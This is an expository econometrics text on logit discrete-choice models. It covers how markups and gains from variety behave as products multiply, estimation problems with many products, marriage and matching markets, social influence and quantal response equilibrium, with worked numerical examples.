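Estimates can be implausible even when only one new kind of product arrives. In Amil Petrin's 2002 study of the minivan, cited by Bajari and Benkard, a logit model implied that minivan buyers valued the option to buy one at an average of $7,414, although the vehicle cost $8,722. It also implied that one in ten consumers would have paid more than $20,000 for the option. With random taste coefficients, the estimated share was still several per cent.

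### Markups under the logit

Suppose n firms each sell one product of the same quality, with the same cost c, and every buyer takes one unit from somebody. If we measure utility in dollars, μ is an amount of money equal to 1/α, and the earlier formula for the markup of a firm with one product becomes μ/(1 − s_j). When all the firms charge the same price, each has a share of 1/n, so

p − c = μ/(1 − 1/n) = μn/(n − 1).

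The markup is 2μ with two firms, 1.11μ with ten and 1.01μ with a hundred. It never falls below μ, even though the products are identical in every respect that the analyst records.

Entry can still eliminate firms' profits. With M buyers, each firm earns Mμ/(n − 1) before fixed costs. If entering costs K, firms keep entering until n reaches 1 + μM/K. Suppose μ is $500, K is $5 million and a region has 100,000 buyers. Then 11 firms enter, while 21 would enter if there were 200,000 buyers. A market with more buyers therefore has more products, but the markup barely changes.

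A planner who maximized the total gain from variety, Mμ ln n, minus the total entry cost, nK, would choose μM/K firms, or ten in the smaller market. By this calculation, the market produces only one product too many. This result depends on the logit's large gains from variety.

### Why the tail decides

When prices are equal, each of a firm's buyers prefers its product to the best rival product by some margin. A buyer leaves if the firm raises its price by more than her margin, so the firm can charge a high markup only if many of its buyers have large margins. With many rivals, a buyer's taste shock for the best rival product is almost always far in the upper tail of the distribution. The firm's markup then depends on how far its own buyers' shocks for its product tend to exceed that level.

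The hazard rate of the shocks, f(ε)/(1 − F(ε)), determines how the average margin changes as rivals are added. Where the rate is high, a shock that exceeds ε probably exceeds it only slightly. For a Gumbel distribution the hazard rate approaches 1/μ, so the average margin stays close to μ however many rivals there are. For a normal distribution the rate keeps rising, so the margin shrinks. A standard normal shock that exceeds 3 does so by 0.28 on average, and one that exceeds 5 does so by 0.19. For a uniform distribution the rate goes to infinity at the upper limit, because no shock can exceed that limit.

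Bajari and Benkard conclude that markups in this symmetric market go to zero as firms multiply if and only if the hazard rate grows without limit at the top of the distribution. Their formula for the markup is

p − c = 1 / (n · E[f(M)]),

where M is the highest shock among a firm's n − 1 rivals and f(M) is the density at that point. A higher density means that more buyers are close to indifferent. The formula gives the following markups when the shocks have a standard deviation of $1.

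| Number of sellers | Uniform | Normal | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.73 | $1.77 | $1.56 |
| 10 | $0.35 | $0.65 | $0.87 |
| 100 | $0.03 | $0.40 | $0.79 |
| 1,000 | $0.003 | $0.31 | $0.78 |

With two sellers, the three distributions give similar markups. With 1,000, the Gumbel markup is more than 200 times the uniform one.

In 2016 Xavier Gabaix and co-authors used extreme-value theory to generalise the comparison. When n is large, the markup is roughly proportional to 1/(n f(q)), where q is the level that a shock exceeds with probability 1/n. With uniform shocks f is constant, so ten times as many sellers cut the markup by 90 per cent. With Gumbel shocks n f(q) approaches 1/μ, and the markup stops falling. With normal shocks the markup falls only about as fast as 1/√(2 ln n). With very long-tailed shocks the markup rises as sellers are added. If the chance of a shock above ε falls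 like 1/ε², the formula implies that four times as many sellers charge twice the markup, because the gap between each buyer's favourite and her second choice widens.

Bajari and Benkard suggest that a model with normal shocks may be better than a logit for markets with many products. With normal shocks, a million sellers in the example would still charge a markup of about $0.21, so the improvement is limited. Allowing tastes for observed attributes to vary can lower the minimum markup if those attributes explain most of what people choose, but it does not remove the minimum as long as each product keeps its own Gumbel shock.

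### A correction for crowding

These results come from giving every buyer an independent shock for each new product, however similar it is to the existing ones. Ackerberg and Rysman (2005), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete-Choice Models*, call this a very strong restriction. As more shops open on a street, the distance between neighbours shrinks, but in a logit the typical gap between the shocks of any two products stays the same. The results also depend on how the analyst counts products, because listing three versions of a BMW instead of one gives each buyer two extra shocks.

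Ackerberg and Rysman illustrate the danger with two fast-food chains. McDonald's has half the market, and the other half eats elsewhere. Burger King then enters at the same price, and each chain gets a quarter. A nested logit that groups the chains would imply that they are perfect substitutes, since Burger King took customers only from McDonald's. But perhaps McDonald's had two restaurants, and one of them became a Burger King. If people go to the nearest restaurant, a small price cut by one chain would attract only some of the other's customers. Because no price changed, these data cannot show how customers respond to prices.

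In the working-paper version, Ackerberg and Rysman (2002) develop two corrections, one of which is additive and attaches the random shocks to shops instead of products. If R_j shops sell product j, its weight in the logit formula is R_j exp(V_j), so the analyst adds ln R_j to its systematic utility, V_j. The number of shops selling each product falls when new products compete for limited shelf space. A simple version of the correction therefore subtracts λ ln J from every V, where J is the number of products, and estimates λ. The log-sum for J equally good products then grows as (1 − λ) ln J. This gives the ordinary logit when λ is 0 and no gain from variety when λ is 1.

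The multiplicative correction lets the scale of the shocks fall as the number of products rises. The first breakfast cereals differed in taste and healthiness, but later ones may differ mainly in the colour of the box, which matters less to buyers. This correction can lower markups as well as the gains from variety. The additive term is the same for every product, so it cancels when buyers compare products, and the minimum markup of μ remains.

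Ackerberg and Rysman tried both corrections on 428 American telephone directories from 1996. Households received between one and eight directories with business listings. In the standard logit, going from one directory to eight raised welfare by more than 400 per cent. The additive correction reduced the gain to 145 per cent and the multiplicative one to 109 per cent.

The evidence for the additive correction is weak, because its estimated terms range from −0.28 to −0.91 with standard errors of about 1. The multiplicative estimates are much more precise and imply that the scale of the shocks is about two-thirds smaller where people have two directories instead of one, with no clear decline after that. The data therefore support a smaller gain from variety than the standard logit implies. They could hardly show that the gain eventually stops, since fewer than 2 per cent of people had five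 or more directories.

### A model without product-specific shocks

Berry and Pakes (2007), in *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model*, remove the product-specific shocks. In their model, buyers care about a fixed list of attributes, such as size and power, and about one unobserved quality that everyone wants more of. They differ only in how much they value the attributes and money. A new product can then help a buyer only by offering a better combination of attributes and price than existing products do.

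To see why the gains are limited, suppose cafés are spaced evenly around a circular road one kilometre long. Customers are spread evenly along the road, and walking costs them $4 a kilometre. With n cafés, the average walk is 1/(4n) kilometres and costs $1/n. Going from 10 cafés to 100 saves the average customer 9 cents, and adding more could save her at most one more cent. The markup in this model is $4/n, so the same increase from 10 cafés to 100 cuts it from 40 cents to 4.

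The model also has drawbacks. It predicts that nobody buys a product that costs more than a better one, but in practice such products usually sell a few units. The shares have no simple formula, and finding the unobserved qualities that match them is slow. Lima (2024), in *Flexible Demand Estimation and Zero Market Shares*, offers a faster estimator that covers this model and also allows products with no sales. Bajari and Benkard (2003) summarise other work in which they found that demand without product-specific shocks can be implausibly sensitive to price, because the model assumes that buyers know about every product. Berry and Pakes regard their model and the standard one as opposite extremes and hope that the truth lies between them.

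One study used simulated data from a market that grew from 75 products to 125 over three years while quality rose and prices fell. Buyers had no product-specific shocks. The true price elasticities for the two cheapest products were −11.0 and −26.8, but a mixed logit with Gumbel shocks gave −1.8 and −2.3. Its estimate of the average gain over the three years was much closer, at $259 compared with the true $266.

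The mixed logit got the gain nearly right because it was fitted to match the market shares in every year. The fit lowered the products' systematic utilities, which offset the extra utility from their shocks. This is only one simulated dataset, but it suggests that the logit's unlimited gains from variety are a bigger problem for forecasting than for measuring past changes, because new products have no observed shares to hold the estimates down.

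### Estimation with many products

Adding products also increases the amount of data an analyst needs. Berry's inversion calculates unobserved quality from ln s_j − ln s_0, so a small error in a share s_j causes an error 1/s_j times as large in the estimated quality. If the shares come from a survey of 10,000 people, a product with a 1 per cent share has about 100 buyers, and sampling error alone gives its estimated quality a standard error of about 0.1. A product with a 0.1 per cent share has about 10 buyers and a standard error of about 0.3.

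Berry, Linton and Pakes (2004) developed the statistical theory for this problem in *Limit Theorems for Estimating the Parameters of Differentiated Product Demand Systems*. When all shares, including that of the outside option, shrink like 1/J, the number of survey respondents must grow like J² for the usual normal approximation to the estimates to hold, so ten times as many products require a hundred times as many respondents. In the plain logit, this is mainly because an error in s_0, the outside option's share, shifts the estimated quality of every product in the same direction, and averaging over more products does not remove it.

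National sales records avoid the survey problem, but calculating a mixed logit's predicted shares requires simulated households, and their number also has to grow in proportion to J². Berry, Linton and Pakes found that growth in proportion to J is enough in a model where products differ only in price and one quality that everyone values. Each product in that model competes only with its neighbours, so a slight change in quality makes many buyers switch, and an error in a share causes only a small error in estimated quality. Berry and Pakes report that 50 simulated buyers were enough for up to 200 products in that model, while a logit with 100 products required more than 2,000.

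A larger survey does not strengthen weak instruments. The attributes of rival cars can serve as instruments only because they affect a car's markup, and Armstrong (2016), in *Large Market Asymptotics for Differentiated Product Demand Estimators*, showed that this effect can disappear too quickly for the instruments to work as the number of products grows. In the plain logit with one product per firm and μ at $4,630, the markup is $4,653 for a car with a 0.5 per cent share and $4,701 for one with a 1.5 per cent share. The instruments would have to work through this $47 difference, while prices differ by thousands of dollars for other reasons.

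With J products, these differences in markups shrink like 1/J, while the random noise in an average over the products shrinks only like 1/√J. As J grows, the noise becomes large relative to the instruments' effect on prices, so the estimated price coefficient does not converge to the true value. The proofs in Armstrong's supplement extend this result to mixed logits in which tastes for attributes vary but everyone has the same price coefficient.

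The instruments can still work if a few firms own most of the products, because a firm's markup depends on its total share, which need not shrink as it adds products. They can also work if the analyst observes many markets with different numbers of products. *Asymptotic theory for differentiated products demand models with many markets* (Freyberger, 2015) provides the theory for that kind of data and a correction for the bias from simulation and survey errors.

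## Matching and social influence in large populations

A car buyer can have any car she is willing to pay for. In marriage and hiring, both sides choose, so what one person can get depends on what others want. With social influence, every option is open to everyone, but an option becomes more attractive as more people pick it. The logit formula can still describe each person's choice in both cases, but the analyst must also find choice probabilities that are consistent with one another.

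### Marriage with transfers

In 1973 the economist Gary Becker treated marriage as a market in which couples can divide the gains from living together however they like. Choo and Siow (2006), in *Who Marries Whom and Why*, combined this idea with McFadden's logit. They sort men into types x and women into types y, for example by age. A man of type x who marries a woman of type y gets

a_xy − t_xy + ε,

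where a_xy is his systematic gain compared with staying single and t_xy is a transfer he makes to her. She gets g_xy + t_xy plus a shock of her own. A negative t means that she compensates him. The shocks are independent Gumbel draws, one for each type of partner and one for staying single. A man may therefore be unusually keen on women of 30, but he does not care which of them he marries.

Staying single is the outside option. Let N_xy be the number of couples of each kind, N_x0 the number of type-x men who stay single and N_0y the number of type-y women who do. In a large population, the logit formula gives

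ln N_xy − ln N_x0 = a_xy − t_xy for men, and
ln N_xy − ln N_0y = g_xy + t_xy for women.

The transfers adjust until the number of type-y wives that type-x men want equals the number of type-y women who want to marry them, so N_xy is the same in both equations. Adding the equations removes the transfer. If Φ_xy = a_xy + g_xy is the couple's joint gain, then

N_xy = √(N_x0 · N_0y) · exp(Φ_xy/2).

Suppose there is one type on each side, with 100 men and 100 women. If Φ is 0, the number of couples equals the number of single men, so 50 couples form. If Φ is 2, the number of couples is 2.72 times the number of single men, so 73 couples form.

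Now suppose there are only 50 women and Φ is still 2, with each spouse gaining 1 before transfers. The formula gives 45 couples, 55 single men and 5 single women. The transfer was zero when there were equal numbers of men and women, but now each husband gives his wife 1.2 units of utility. His systematic gain from marriage falls to −0.2, and the men who marry are those with favourable shocks.

An analyst can invert the formula to calculate Φ from the numbers of couples and single people, without observing any transfers. She cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the husband's preferences and how much from the wife's. A man's odds of marrying reveal only his net gain, a_xy − t_xy, and a man with a small net gain may dislike the marriage or may be making a large transfer. She also needs data on single people because, as Chiappori, Nguyen and Salanié (2026) point out in *The Econometrics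 of Matching with Transferable Utility*, marriages alone cannot show how much people value being married.

### American marriages in the 1970s

Choo and Siow applied the model to Americans aged 16 to 75, using census counts of unmarried people and official marriage records, which about ten states did not supply. Between 1970 and 1980, the number of unmarried men in their data rose from 16.0 to 23.4 million and the number of unmarried women from 19.6 to 27.2 million, as the baby-boom generation reached adulthood. But the number of marriages rose only from 3.24 million in 1971/72 to 3.45 million in 1981/82.

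A rough calculation with one type of man and one type of woman separates the effect of population from that of the gains to marriage. The 1971/72 figures imply a Φ of −3.0, which is negative because most unmarried people did not marry within the two years. With the same Φ, the larger population of 1980 would have produced about 4.6 million marriages. The actual number was more than a million lower, so the estimated gains fell. Using age as the type, Choo and Siow found that the gains fell most sharply for people between 16 and 30.

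Choo and Siow asked how much of this fall was due to legal abortion. Some states had made abortion easier to obtain before the Supreme Court extended access to the whole country in Roe v. Wade in 1973. Choo and Siow compared how the gains changed over the decade in the early-reforming states and in the others. They estimated that if the other states had also partly legalised abortion early, there would have been 45,440 fewer marriages in 1971/72, or 1.4 per cent of the total. Partial legalisation accounts for about 20 per cent of the fall in the marriage rate of 22-year-old men.

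The usual method, which compares marriage rates separately for each sex, gave inconsistent answers. Men's rates implied 196,270 fewer marriages and women's rates implied 7,080 fewer, although every marriage in the data had one husband and one wife. The matching model avoids this because it requires the numbers of husbands and wives to be equal. But it still assumes that, without the reforms, the gains would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states.

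### Matching with other shocks

The model inherits a two-sided version of IIA. Suppose that men and women each come in two types, with or without a degree. In the ratio

(N_11 · N_22) / (N_12 · N_21),

the numbers of single people cancel, which leaves exp((Φ_11 + Φ_22 − Φ_12 − Φ_21)/2). The ratio therefore stays the same however many graduates there are. The independence of the shocks is also doubtful when the types are ages, since a man who is unusually keen on women of 30 is probably keen on women of 31 too.

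Galichon and Salanié (2021), in *Cupid’s Invisible Hand*, showed that the approach does not need Gumbel shocks. They keep the assumption of separability, under which the joint gain of man i and woman j is

Φ_xy + ε_iy + η_xj.

A man's taste shock for a woman depends on her only through her type, and the same holds for a woman's shock for a man. This rules out a man especially liking a particular woman for a trait that the data do not record.

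Under separability, the market outcome maximises

Σ N_xy Φ_xy + E(N),

where E is a generalised entropy, similar to the entropy term of the representative consumer. It measures the total gain from unobserved tastes when people marry in the pattern N. At the maximum, the systematic gain from one more couple of type xy equals the loss of entropy that the couple causes:

Φ_xy = −∂E/∂N_xy.

Once the analyst has chosen a distribution for the shocks, she can calculate every Φ from a table of marriages and single people. With Gumbel shocks, the calculation reduces to Choo and Siow's formula. Other distributions allow correlated tastes for partners of similar ages, or shocks whose spread differs between groups. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains that without shocks, the observed marriages would only put bounds on Φ, because the best assignment usually stays the same when Φ changes a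 little.

The method fits any table exactly, whatever distribution the analyst picks, so the fit cannot show which distribution is right. To compare distributions, Galichon and Salanié restricted how Φ could vary with the spouses' ages and refitted part of Choo and Siow's data. In an earlier version of their paper (2020), they report that the fit improved notably when they let the spread of the shocks differ by sex and age. This comparison depends on the restriction they placed on Φ.

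Separability implies that if 1,000 couples consist of two graduates each, one could shuffle the husbands among the wives without making anybody better or worse off. Chiappori and colleagues simulated markets of 1,000 people in which separability failed because each possible couple also had its own shock. A separable model then overestimated the gains from marriage, since the extra shocks gave everyone more chances of a good match. But its estimate of Φ_11 + Φ_22 − Φ_12 − Φ_21, which measures how much couples gain from having similar education, was almost unbiased even when the couples' own shocks made up 60 per cent of the unobserved variation. This is reassuring because that quantity mainly determines who marries whom, although the simulations covered only two types on each side.

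Precise estimates need large samples. With two types on each side and no data on single people, a standard error of 0.1 for this number requires at least 6,400 marriages. If one of the four kinds of couple makes up only 0.1 per cent of those 6,400 marriages, the standard error is at least 0.79.

The same model can describe a labour market. Matsushita, Ikegami and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Matching Markets with Constraints*, studied how a government could bring more doctors to rural hospitals, a problem in Japan's residency programme. In their simulated example, 0.15 units of doctors fill rural posts, and the target is 0.18. A subsidy for rural posts reaches the target and lowers total surplus from 4.94 to 4.92. Capping the number of urban posts, as regulators often do, also reaches the target but lowers the surplus to 4.41, because it leaves many doctors without a post.

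### When partners cannot bargain

Some markets restrict or forbid transfers. A pupil cannot pay a state school to admit her, and a trainee doctor may have to accept a fixed salary. Economists usually predict that such markets will produce a stable matching, in which no participant would rather be unmatched and no two participants prefer each other to their current partners.

The economist John Dagsvik published a logit model of this kind in 2000. In it, each person has a separate Gumbel shock for every possible partner, not just for every type. Dagsvik found the matches by equating the supply and demand for each type, and described their limit as the market grows, assuming they converge. Menzel (2015), in *Large Matching Markets as Two‐Sided Demand Systems*, proved that stable matchings do converge, and that the shocks need not be Gumbel.

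To see how the limit arises, take 10,000 women and 10,000 men with no recorded differences. A woman's systematic utility from marrying a man is U, and his from marrying her is V. She can choose only among the men who prefer her to their current situation. If S men are available to her in this sense, and if staying single gives her the best of K shocks, the logit formula makes her probability of staying single

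K / (K + S exp(U)) = 1/(1 + Γ_w), with Γ_w = S exp(U)/K.

If Γ_m is the corresponding number for men, a given man is available to her with probability of about exp(V)/(K(1 + Γ_m)). Multiplying by the number of men, n, gives S, and therefore

Γ_w = (n/K²) · exp(U + V)/(1 + Γ_m).

The equation for Γ_m is the same with the sexes exchanged. If K, the number of shocks for staying single, stayed fixed as the market grew, n/K² would grow without limit and everybody would marry, while hardly anybody would if K grew in proportion to n. Menzel therefore lets K grow like √n, which keeps n/K² at 1 and the share of single people between zero and one.

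In the example, K is 100. If U and V are zero, Γ_w and Γ_m are both 0.618, so each woman has about 62 men available to her and 38 per cent of people marry. A woman's own tastes slightly affect who is available to her, because rejecting one man can start a chain of changes among other people. The calculation ignores this effect, which Menzel proved is negligible in large markets.

With several types, the number of couples in the limit is

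N_xy = N_x0 · N_0y · exp(U_xy + V_xy)/K².

Choo and Siow's formula contains the square root of the product of the two numbers of single people, so doubling the population doubles the number of marriages. This formula contains the product itself, so the share of people who marry rises with the population. If the example had 20,000 people on each side and K stayed at 100, that share would rise from 38 to 50 per cent. More people of the same type bring new shocks, which improve the chances of a good match, just as new products do in the logit model of demand.

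### Which shocks lead to the logit

In a 2013 draft of the article, Menzel requires the shocks to be independent across partners and to have an upper tail of the Gumbel type. The tail condition means that the amount by which a shock exceeds a very high level, suitably rescaled, is approximately exponentially distributed. Gumbel, normal and gamma distributions meet this condition, but Pareto and uniform distributions do not.

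When someone has many available partners, only the upper tail of the shock distribution affects the choice, and exponential tails produce logit probabilities. But the analyst must also adjust the spread of the shocks as the market grows. If normal shocks keep the same spread, a small systematic advantage has a growing effect on choices as options multiply, as in the example with 1,000 products of each type. Menzel prevents this by increasing the spread of normal shocks roughly in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the market size.

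The logit is therefore the limit of a sequence of markets that Menzel constructed so that it would converge, and real markets need not grow in this way. With normal shocks, convergence is also very slow. The error in approximating the best shock shrinks like 1/ln n, where n is the number of options, so squaring n only halves the error.

Independence is the more restrictive assumption. If the data leave out a trait everybody finds attractive, such as charm, people's shocks for a charming person will all tend to be high. The model allows such agreement only in U and V.

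### Why only the joint surplus shows

U and V appear in the formula only as a sum. If women's utility from marrying graduates rises by 1 and graduates' utility from marrying these women falls by 1, the women become more willing and the graduates less willing by the same factor, so the number of couples of each type stays the same. An analyst who finds that graduates usually marry graduates cannot tell whether the men or the women prefer such matches.

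This resembles Choo and Siow's result, but U + V has a different meaning. Φ measures a gain that the couple can share when transfers are possible. Without transfers, U and V each measure one side's systematic tastes relative to the spread of that side's own shocks. U and V may have no common unit, and the market does not maximise their sum.

The typical number of stable matchings also grows exponentially with the number of people in the market. Menzel proved that they all lead to the same shares of couples of each type in the limit. Individuals may still care a great deal which matching occurs, because it determines whom they marry. Greinecker and Kah (2021), in *Pairwise Stable Matching in Large Economies*, justify working with infinite populations more generally. They proved that stable matchings in their infinite model are exactly the limits of stable matchings in finite markets, with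 or without transfers.

The result that the choice among stable matchings hardly matters depends on the outside option. Ashlagi, Braverman and Zhao (2023), in *Welfare Distribution in Two-sided Random Matching Markets*, studied markets with logit preferences and equal numbers on each side, where everybody finds a partner. They cite Boris Pittel's earlier result that, when all preference rankings are equally likely, the average rank of men's partners multiplied by that of women's partners is roughly the number of people on each side. With 10,000 on each side, if men get their tenth choice on average, women get about their thousandth. Another stable matching may reverse these positions.

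Ashlagi and colleagues extended this trade-off to people who differ in their recorded characteristics. They calculate a fitness score for each person that reflects how strongly she can compete for partners and doesn't depend on the matching. Once adjusted for fitness, the ranks that people on one side give their partners are approximately exponentially distributed in every stable matching, and the average on one side determines the average on the other. Like Menzel, they assume that no one is overwhelmingly more attractive than anyone else.

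### When people follow the crowd

William Brock and Steven Durlauf used the logit to study social influence in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001). Suppose commuters can cycle or drive, and cycling feels safer when more people do it. If cycling counts as +1 and driving as −1, the average choice m is 0 when half the commuters cycle and 1 when all do. Social influence adds Jm to the utility of cycling and subtracts it from the utility of driving, where J measures the strength of the influence.

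If neither option has a private advantage, cycling leads by 2Jm. With β as the reciprocal of the scale of the shocks, the logit formula gives

P(cycle) = 1/(1 + exp(−2βJm)).

The average choice is P(cycle) − P(drive), or 2P(cycle) − 1. In a large population it must equal the m that people expected, which gives the condition

m = tanh(βJm),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero.

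If βJ is at most 1, the only solution is m = 0, so half the commuters cycle. If βJ is 1.5, the solutions are zero and about ±0.86. Zero is unstable. If people expect m to be 0.1, the formula gives 0.15, and if they then expect 0.15, it gives 0.22. Repeating this brings m to about 0.86, where 93 per cent of commuters cycle. If expectations start slightly below zero, m falls to about −0.86, where only 7 per cent cycle.

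Two cities with identical residents, roads and weather can therefore end up with opposite habits. In the earlier examples, a larger population made total choices easier to predict. Here it makes each of the two possible outcomes easier to predict, but the model does not determine which one occurs. Menzel's equations avoid this problem because competition weakens feedback. When men have more women to choose from, fewer men are available to each woman, whereas each new cyclist makes cycling more attractive.

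Small changes in private utility can have large effects near a tipping point. Suppose βJ is still 1.5, the scale of the shocks is 1, and the population starts at the outcome where 7 per cent cycle. If better bike lanes give cycling a private utility lead of 0.40, the share of cyclists rises to about 18 per cent, but with a lead of 0.42 the low outcome no longer exists and the share eventually rises to 96 per cent. An analyst who fitted an ordinary logit to the small early increase would badly underestimate the effect of a further slight improvement in the lanes.

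J, the strength of social influence, is hard to measure from data on who cycles where. People in the same neighbourhood may make similar choices because they influence one another, or because they share flat streets that the data do not record. Only the first explanation implies that persuading one person to cycle will encourage others.

### Logit choices in games

Brock and Durlauf's condition is closely related to quantal response equilibrium, a game theory concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995). They replaced the perfect optimisers of standard theory with players whose payoffs include random shocks. In equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities follow from the other players' probabilities and the distribution of the shocks. If the shocks are Gumbel, the choice probabilities follow the logit formula,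 with expected payoffs in place of systematic utility. An equilibrium of the cycling model is a quantal response equilibrium with very many players, each of whom responds to the average choice.

A small game illustrates the difference from standard theory. Ann chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right. Ann wins 4 if they choose up and left, and 1 if they choose down and right. Bob wins 1 in the other two cases. In the Nash equilibrium, which is the standard prediction, Ann chooses up exactly half the time, since otherwise Bob would always pick the same side. Raising her prize from 4 to 40 would not change how often she chooses up.

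In the logit equilibrium with a scale of 1, Ann chooses up with probability p and Bob chooses left with probability q, where

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(5q − 1))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − 2p))).

The solution is p = 0.72 and q = 0.39. Ann goes for the large prize more often than Nash equilibrium predicts, as people tend to do in experiments with such games. As the scale of the shocks falls to zero, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

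McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit version of quantal response equilibrium to several earlier experiments and found that it often described behaviour better than Nash equilibrium. But Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008) that a good fit may be very weak evidence for quantal response equilibrium, because an analyst who can choose any distribution for the shocks can use it to reproduce any behaviour in any single game.

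For example, suppose up pays Ann 1 more than down on average, yet people in her position choose up only 10 per cent of the time. This is possible if the shocks favour down by 2 for nine people in ten and favour up by 18 for the tenth. The shocks average zero, and everyone maximises utility. The argument is similar to the earlier one about commuters who drive although the bus has a systematic advantage, except that here the experimenter knows the payoffs and adjusts the shocks to fit the choices.

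The criticism is weaker against the logit version, whose only free parameter in a single game is the scale. With Gumbel shocks, players must choose better-paying actions more often, so the logit cannot explain why only 10 per cent choose up. An experimenter can test it further by estimating the scale in one game and using it to predict behaviour in another with different payoffs. This test assumes the scale stays the same, which may be wrong if people take more care when the stakes are higher.
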